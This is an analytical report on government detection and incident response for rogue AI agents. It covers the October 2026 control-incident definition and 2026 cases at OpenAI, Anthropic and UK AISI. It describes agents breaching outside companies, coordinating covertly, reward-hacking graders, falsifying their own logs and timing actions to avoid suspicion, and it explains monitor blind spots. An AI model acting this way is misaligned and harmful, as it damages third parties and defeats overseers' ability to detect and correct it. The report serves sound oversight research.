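# Monitoring and incident response for rogue AI behaviour: what government detection capacity would require

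## What rogue AI behaviour is, and which public bodies watch for it

Rogue AI behaviour is significant action by an AI agent that breaks the limits its operator set and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. It includes fairly mundane events, such as a coding assistant deleting files outside its project, and the break-ins at outside companies that put the subject in the news in 2026. It concerns governments because it can harm people who have no connection with the agent, and because operators have not always noticed what their agents did.

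A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. Software called a harness connects the two by giving the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request, returns the result and prompts the model for its next step. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, describes this as a loop of ask, act and report, which can run for days. Because the requests pass through the harness, an operator can keep a full record of the run, which engineers call the trajectory, containing the model's reasoning, outputs, tool calls and their results.

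Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks, often hard ones in programming or computer security, and seeing how far the agents get. These test runs normally take place in a sandbox, a test machine wholly or partly cut off from other systems. The operator is whoever is running the agent at the time, whether the developer, an evaluator, a government agency or a customer.

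The subject became urgent in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's AI software. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) reports that the break-in at first looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that by October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or evaluation. The article, written by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, puts the likely number above 80.

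### The October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and National Security Agency (NSA) published a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The Vanguard USA reports that it is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

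In the October document, "super intelligence" means only AI. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in everything except statutory documents (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The White House's stated reason is that "artificial" implies mere imitation of human intelligence (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). For now, SI has the same meaning that AI has in statute, not the one researchers have long given "superintelligence", which is a system far beyond human ability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt.

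The document's central term is "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the intended task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

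The policies can be "explicit or implicit", so an operator who never thought to forbid emails to strangers can still count such an email as a breach. "Significant" is a matter of judgement, and two honest operators could disagree about it. The agencies' definition also extends beyond computer security. Their examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties, and making unauthorised financial transactions.

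The agencies distinguish the new term, "control incident", from the older "cybersecurity incident", for which NIST's standard guide is Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both. If a rogue agent breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital has a cybersecurity incident and the agent's operator has a control incident, and each holds different parts of the evidence.

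NIST staff had outlined a similar contrast in May in a set of workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The slides separated incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which it is the subject, meaning that its use or failure causes harm. The "subject" category was broad enough to cover both a criminal using a model to help build a bioweapon and a model inventing facts. The October definition draws on part of that category but changes the test, because a control incident must involve a breach of limits but need not cause harm.

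That change affects which events a register would capture, and how soon. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) took the more common approach, defining incidents as events involving the use of agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. In July 2026, agents in tests run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acted against real projects and people, yet investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. A harm-based register would probably omit those events, which a control-based register would include. For a body that wants early warning, the control-based test seems clearly better, because a breach can be seen when it happens, while harm may take months to surface. Its drawback is that incident counts are harder to compare across operators. Each operator sets its own limits, so one with loose limits will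 record fewer incidents than a strict one whose agents behave the same way.

### What falls outside it

Several kinds of event look like rogue behaviour from a distance. The table sorts them by what set off the action.

| Event | What set off the action | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue behaviour | The agent's own choice of steps, against its operator's limits | Yes, if significant |
| Misuse by a human | A person who directs the agent to do harm | No |
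| Prompt injection | An instruction that an attacker hid in an email, web page or file the agent reads | No: the agencies treat the action as instructed |
| Backdoored model | A hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model | No: the agencies treat the action as instructed |
| Ordinary malfunction | An error, such as an invented fact or a wrong figure | Only if the error carries the agent past a limit in some significant way |

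Prompt injection is the exclusion most likely to surprise people, because a hijacked agent can do as much damage as a rogue one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a test of Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent in which an email with malicious instructions let the testers extract sensitive user information. Under the October definition, this is an attack on an AI system, which existing cybersecurity rules cover.

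Rogue behaviour is hardest to distinguish from malfunction. Raunak and Cihon list "reward hacking", in which a model scores well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was for, as a malfunction. Many people would call the same conduct rogue. The October wording does not distinguish between an agent that misread a limit and one that disregarded it, which is probably wise because the two are hard to tell apart. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted", and that it will sometimes report afterwards that everything went fine. Such a false report could be concealment or another error.

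These categories may change again. NIST plans to revise its standard guide, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible structure in which Part A covers cybersecurity incidents involving AI and Part B covers misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would then cover both human misuse and rogue behaviour, which the October document separates.

### From breaking in to loss of control

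*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, which human intruders have practised for decades. Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to contain the agent. Both have already happened. Sourbut regards full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. An agent in full escape would keep running on machines its developer cannot switch off. Insider infiltration would involve an agent working against an organisation from a trusted position within it. Corporate security officers have begun to consider this risk. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint argues that "insiders" now include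 AI agents operating inside a business.

The Hugging Face intrusion combined a break-out with a break-in. *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, by two Wall Street Journal reporters in Mint, notes that many of the other 2026 cases involved no break-out, because the testers had given the models internet access. An alarm at the edge of a test machine can detect an agent breaking out, but not an agent with permitted internet access breaking in somewhere else. In that case, the earliest trace may well be in the victim's logs. After a full escape, the evidence would be with whichever company was supplying, possibly unknowingly, the computing power.

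The same reporters call the 2026 cases "loss-of-control episodes", a loose use of a contested term. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found that they diverge. Some define loss of control as losing reliable direction or oversight of a system, while others require that no clear path to regaining control remains. They also differ on whether the term covers failures that already occur or only those of highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The term nonetheless appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

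Apollo Research, which studies deception and related risks in advanced models, then set the definitions aside and worked from scenarios. Its staff reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and placed them on two scales. Severity combines the number of people affected with the degree of harm. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. Three bands came out of this:

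- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and maximally severe, which Apollo Research equates with human extinction.

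The bands are approximate, as Apollo Research acknowledges, and a permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not fit clearly into either of the upper two. Still, the scale helps keep incidents in proportion. Based on what the companies and UK AISI have disclosed, the 2026 incidents all look like Deviation. Most of them would also have ended if someone had stopped the run, whereas loss of control, in the sense that matters for emergency planning, means that humans can no longer reliably direct, stop or correct a system. "Rogue AI" is likewise used for events of very different severity. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio used it in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* for autonomous systems that might do catastrophic harm, a far more serious problem than an agent that oversteps a coding task.

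### Three invented cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server and gives it an account that can delete anything. The agent deletes the customer database, and no access control blocks it because the account has permission to run every command. But a person can have the right to use a tool without having authority for every use of it. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. If everyone involved understood "free up space" to mean deleting old files, the deletion broke an implicit limit and counts as a control incident. If the company had told the agent to delete whichever databases looked unused, and it picked the wrong one, the agent carried out an instruction badly and the event is better described as a malfunction. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a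 similar case, in which an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database with its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without confirmation.

If an agent that summarises customer emails reads one telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address, and it complies, this is a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, because an adversary directed the action. Classification is harder if the agent then does things the email never mentioned, and harder still if the planted text came from another agent. Mint reports that during UK AISI's tests, one agent found that a second was using its access to a code-sharing site and left it a text file proposing shared rules so that both could continue. It is unclear whether a rogue agent counts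 as an "adversarial source" for the agent that reads its note. The phrase "one or more SI agents" suggests treating the pair as a single control incident, which seems sensible.

In the last case, an agent has to answer a difficult research question, and the data it needs is behind a login on another firm's server. The agent finds an exposed password, uses it to log in, and returns a correct answer. This is the central case for the October definition. The action is "uninstructed" because the operator set the goal but nobody directed the agent to log in. An operator might reply that it had told the agent to use every available means. If that reply were accepted, careless instructions would keep incidents off the record. The word "implicit" is the main safeguard against this, because few operators would accept that they had meant to authorise a break-in.

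### What responders know when the alarm sounds

All three verdicts relied on knowing what the operator said and what the agent had read, but responders usually know neither when an alarm is raised. A specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes this objection in a sponsored BleepingComputer article, summarised in Arabic by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The specialist argues that the distinction between instructed and uninstructed action is hard to apply in practice because the agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens. Investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust has an obvious commercial interest in that approach, and Mitiga has one in its executive's similar complaint in TechRadar that the agencies left injected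 and backdoored agents out of the definition. The specialist's argument is still sound. Hugging Face faced what looked like a criminal gang, and its staff could not have used the October definition to find out otherwise on the day.

Sometimes the cause stays unclear for much longer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They also said that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident frameworks handle badly, and warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident extends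 may suspend far more of a system than necessary.

The line between instructed and uninstructed action cannot guide the first response, so responders have to work from what they can observe, such as what the agent is accessing, which credentials it is using, and whether it is still running. The distinction becomes useful afterwards, because different causes call for different repairs. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and close the channel through which the text arrived. After an uninstructed action there is no attacker, and investigators urgently need to find out whether other copies of the same model are doing the same thing in other runs. The operator can often determine the cause first, since it holds the record of the agent's run and can search it for planted text. Victims and government agencies don't have that record unless the operator shares it. Any public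 detection system would therefore need alarms that work whatever the cause, and incident categories that staff can revise.

Similar reasoning applies to "malicious", a word press accounts use freely for these agents. If maliciousness requires ill will, nobody can establish it from a log, and perhaps not by any other means. SC Media's commentary on the Hugging Face case, *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place*, argues that the agent needed no malicious intent, only enough capability to treat controls as obstacles. Newport is sceptical even of "rogue". He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and leave it unwatched for days, and he blames the companies. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses a July article whose headline denied that OpenAI's models had gone "rogue", and describes the incident as the clearest warning so far that AI may be approaching catastrophic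 capability. The two positions are at least partly compatible, because an action can be uninstructed and still be the operator's fault.

A pattern of actions is enough to detect rogue behaviour. Security software already flags programs that harvest passwords without establishing a motive. Motive in a limited sense still matters to investigators because it helps them predict what an agent will do next. Mint reports that in one of UK AISI's tests, an Anthropic model reasoned that it should wait a few minutes before posting from a false account because the delay would look more believable. Whether or not this shows anything like malice, the model was adjusting its behaviour to what an observer would find suspicious, and a monitor built to catch clumsy agents could miss that.

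### The public bodies

Six public bodies have remits that relate to rogue AI behaviour. Each began with testing, cybersecurity or regulation and took up rogue AI later.

- UK AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. Mint calls it a regulator, but it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' cooperation.
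- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber defence and helps organisations through serious attacks. A break-in by a rogue agent at a British company would come to it as a cyber incident, whatever the cause.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, sits within NIST and was until recently CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It developed the October document with the NSA and CISA, drawing on what ExecutiveGov describes as its experience of running secure tests of frontier models. Its testing programme includes pre-release evaluation of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. It also takes voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses.
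- The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center takes the same voluntary reports. It appears to be the renamed Artificial Intelligence Security Center, whose first guidance, as Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reported, was for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors.
- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and supports the operators of critical infrastructure. It receives the cybersecurity incident reports that US law requires, including those in which the intruder turns out to be an agent.
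- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It is the only body of the six that oversees model developers as such under binding law.

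## How the incidents of 2026 were noticed, and how late

Hugging Face, rather than any of the six bodies, discovered the break-in at the company. OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

Detection delay is the time between an agent's act and when a responsible human learns of it. This figure can mislead on its own, because an operator might know for weeks before telling anyone, and a victim might discover a break-in within hours without knowing who was behind it. It therefore helps to separate four dates: the act, its detection, the notice to the victim or a government, and public disclosure.

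In June, on-call staff at OpenAI saw much of what its agents were doing and advised that the test could continue. Whether this counts as detection depends on whether someone has to understand what an act means or only see it. The table gives the dates when each act was first seen and first understood, where they differ.

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for Anthropic's fourth case come from Reuters and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The interval is a range where a company gave only the month of an act.

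| Case | Act | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Act to detection | Act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and use strangers' Hugging Face credentials | 26 May | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity at around the time | No date published | August | Days at most, but with no effective response | Up to 92 days |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; OpenAI recognised the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI told the software's developer on 6 July | August | 1 day to the alert, 9 to recognition | Up to 61 days |
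| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | At most 2 days for the victim, 9 for the operator | 5 days; 10 until OpenAI named itself |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 91 to 120 days |
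| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches a third party | January | After the July review | By 9 September | 9 September | At least 174 days | 221 to 251 days |

In the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first three cases, almost all of the delay was in noticing the incident. Anthropic contacted the victims within three days of finding those three cases and told the public within six. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the takeover of the internal server, most of the delay was in telling the public. OpenAI recognised the takeover after nine days and told the software's developer the next day, but the public did not hear about it until August.

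### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To see its models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing such work. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone, but the agents shared an internal server from which they could fetch software packages.

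ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and in OpenAI's tests no model solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given an impossible task began looking for some other way to pass. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave one another messages on the shared server.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' activity. Three hours after the first post on the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to others, and the group developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans.

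Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit it straight away because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated grader would also inspect the record of each run and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to get round it. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many of the agents were trying to find files that would show how the grader worked.

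On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next morning it found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

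Much of the attack then stopped for reasons unrelated to detection. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, though they suspect that an outside process killed the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

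On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was behind the agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The blogger Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents entered the company's production systems. Counted from then, OpenAI's delay is 11 days rather than nine.

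OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data.

Two days later a security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents in another ExploitGym run were taking control of machines. OpenAI did not at first connect this activity with Hugging Face. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after one of the agents had solved its original task. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. The company said it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its evidence.

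Each company had part of the answer. Hugging Face had the name of a server and OpenAI had the stolen credentials, but they had not compared the two. They did so because the agents went on to attack OpenAI as well and set off an alarm there. Without that second attack, it is hard to say when OpenAI would have found out.

### The signs OpenAI missed

The behaviour had been building for two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. On the same day agents in an unrelated workload, which did have filtered web access, picked up exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, used them on the platform and created a repository there. Around that time an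 internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 46 days after the credentials were used, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their traffic knocked the server offline late on 4 July.

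The investigation that followed on 5 July found the takeover. OpenAI shut the server down, built a new one, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported the flaw to the software's developer. When it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

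Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both criticisms seem fair, but the failure to act is more instructive. The June alarm went off within a day and reached people who could have ended the run. The hacking probably looked normal because the test asked agents to hack things. In July, staff responded to a serious incident by repairing the server, and gave less thought to the agents that had broken it. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so no single team could recognise it.

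OpenAI took 55 days from 26 May to understand what its agents were doing. More monitoring would have helped only if someone had known how to interpret the results. The company now estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This estimate may well be right, but it was made with hindsight, and no outside investigator has published a test of it. To be useful, the page would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

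### What the August reports examined

Two reports came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI, jointly produced the other, though press coverage sometimes credits them with separate investigations.

OpenAI's report covers the technical course of the attack, the earlier events, the attack on its own systems, the behaviour of its models in training and the changes it planned. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. The report is the fullest public account of any of the 2026 cases and is unusually candid in places. It is also a company's account of its own mistakes, and OpenAI was still reviewing how it handles such incidents when it published the report.

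The outside investigation had a narrower brief, covering what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all of the evidence came from 7 July onwards. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

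OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the main message board and, by the third visit, about 1,300 records of agents' runs with the reasoning intact. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research model that drove most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what they published. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

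The first two visits show how much an investigation depends on who selects the evidence. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It did not provide a set covering nearly every agent that had used the board until the investigators pointed out the gaps. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They substantially revised their report during this process.

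The investigators could read only a little of the material themselves, even with six days and 1,300 records, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. One assistant described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues disclose these problems. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

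Their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how the behaviour arose in training. They saw only one agent record from before 6 July. The public account of the missed signs therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for cases where a model had reached the internet. It halted all its cyber evaluations because of what it found on the first day, and by the second day it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest from April. Irregular, an outside company, had provided the test environment. In each prompt, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

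- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into it. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to go further into that company's systems.
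- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of the victims had complained. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. The registry's security system had automatically removed the malicious package within about an hour, but registries remove bad packages routinely, and the removal did not lead anyone back to Anthropic for weeks.

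In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress pressed Anthropic on the delay, noting that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months and that the review began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. They also complained that Anthropic had not provided information they had asked for. Anthropic has said that it is arranging an independent review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. This would be more access than METR had at OpenAI.

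According to SecurityWeek, the July search overlooked a separate batch of affected transcripts, and a wider scan found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September. It has the longest delay in the table, and it came to light at a company that was already looking hard for this kind of event. A false tip to police in Philadelphia, attributed to an Anthropic model, reportedly went unnoticed for 72 days. That figure warrants more caution than the dates of the breaches, which Anthropic published itself.

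### Who noticed, and what kind of isolation there was

In UK AISI's July tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A case involving Australia's Medicare portal dates from 18 June, and the Australian government reportedly heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. How much of that delay was due to late detection rather than late reporting depends on when the operator found out. Google's case involving its Gemini model dates from May, and Meta has also disclosed unauthorised behaviour by agents. OpenAI had another case on 20 September and disclosed it before the end of the month.

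The well-documented cases differ in who noticed first. In the Hugging Face case, it was the victim. OpenAI, as operator, noticed the takeover of its package server in June and July and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. Later reviews of stored records uncovered all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Outside investigators have added much detail, but they did not raise the first alarm in any of these cases.

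The incidents also differ in how the agents were supposed to be contained. OpenAI's July agents overcame existing isolation barriers, while Anthropic's isolation was misconfigured. Some tests had no isolation because the testers wanted agents to have internet access, and UK AISI's tests seem to belong in this group. OpenAI's May activity belongs there only in part, since some of the agents that used strangers' credentials had web access by design.

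An alarm at the edge of a sandbox detects only agents that have to break out, so agents that already have internet access are likely to be noticed later. OpenAI's tools picked up some of its agents' activity, although its staff misread it. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have revealed the problem sooner. A delay of three months or more is not very surprising, because the operator believed there was no access to monitor and the victims had no reason to suspect an AI company.

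### Rogue agents, or agents doing what training rewarded

OpenAI calls the July conduct misaligned and attributes it largely to reward hacking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its agents as having turned against the company. OpenAI's evidence is fairly strong. It reviewed the research model's training and found agents earning reward for this kind of behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and got full credit. Agents also probed systems they should not have touched more often as a training run went on. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

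Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but he was judging the company rather than the agents' conduct.

Wijk and colleagues found from records of the agents' reasoning that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one declined to take part, but most carried on. None alerted a human, and a search of all the records found only between three and six agents that considered doing so.

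Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results might help others to pass. These sacrifices are hard to explain simply as reward-seeking, since an agent interested only in its own score would have refused. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and that the habit carried over to unapproved channels. That is plausible, and one of its researchers suggested much the same to the outside investigators, but testing it was beyond their scope. OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, that training had then reinforced the habit, and that some agents had earned reward for probing systems outside their task. Training therefore rewarded early forms of what happened in July, but the sacrifices are harder to trace to any particular reward.

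Anthropic holds that its first three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This seems right for the early part of each run, since a model that hacks after being told it is in a simulated hacking contest and asked to hack has not obviously gone rogue. The later part is harder to excuse. Opus 4.7 came to recognise in all four of its runs that its target was a real company, and it continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was fake. By September, SecurityWeek was reporting that Mythos 5's recklessness worried Anthropic most.

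The dispute is partly about words. Under the October definition, the Hugging Face attack is rogue behaviour whatever caused it, because nobody instructed it and it broke the operator's limits. "Rewarded by training" is a claim about the cause, so it is compatible with that label. But the two readings suggest looking in different places.

If training is the source, the behaviour should be fairly predictable. It is most likely when a task is impossible, an expected tool is missing or an agent can keep going for days, so an operator could watch those cases most closely. Milder versions should also appear during training, weeks before anything serious, as they did at OpenAI. A single confirmed case would also be a reason to search every other run of the same model.

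If the agents knowingly override limits and side with one another, an operator cannot rely on them to report trouble and should hesitate to use copies of a model to monitor it. The operator also needs records that agents cannot access. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs, and about 7% of the records contained some entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small tests, and the agents talked about deceiving the automated grader but hardly ever about deceiving people. The researchers caution that they might have missed more skilful tampering.

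Anthropic's cases suggest that both approaches can miss the same kind of incident. When a model mistakes a real company for part of a game, its reasoning shows no sign of intentional wrongdoing and reads like an ordinary attempt to win. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning could miss the incident, but a log of the outside addresses the agent contacted would reveal it.

### The incidents nobody has found

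The figures in this section cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the July disclosures, rightly cautioned that two announcements in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, but there are several reasons to think the known cases are an undercount. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. Two of its victims did not know anything had happened. The Decoder notes that an earlier METR report documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has urged companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Mitiga executive's estimate of more than 80 cases, compared with the roughly 30 that companies had disclosed by October, also suggests an undercount, though it is one vendor's guess.

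The recorded delays are also biased downwards. An incident enters the table only after somebody finds it, so those that take longest to find are missing. Recent months look better than they should for the same reason. By early October, a September incident could be in the table only if it had been found within about a month. Short delays late in the year might mean that companies had improved, or only that the incidents with long delays had not yet been found.

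Incident counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic feature so heavily here partly because they searched their records and published what they found. A developer that kept poor logs would appear to have had fewer incidents than either.

Rates would be more informative than counts, but the available rates differ widely. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while UK AISI's figure works out at about one in twelve. The difference is little help in judging whose agents behave better, because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations and UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions of any kind in a small set of tests. A usable rate would need a common definition, a known number of runs, and an estimate of how many incidents the search misses. Anthropic's fourth case shows that even a review of more than 140,000 runs can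 miss incidents.

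## Isolated test machines, and how realistic they can be

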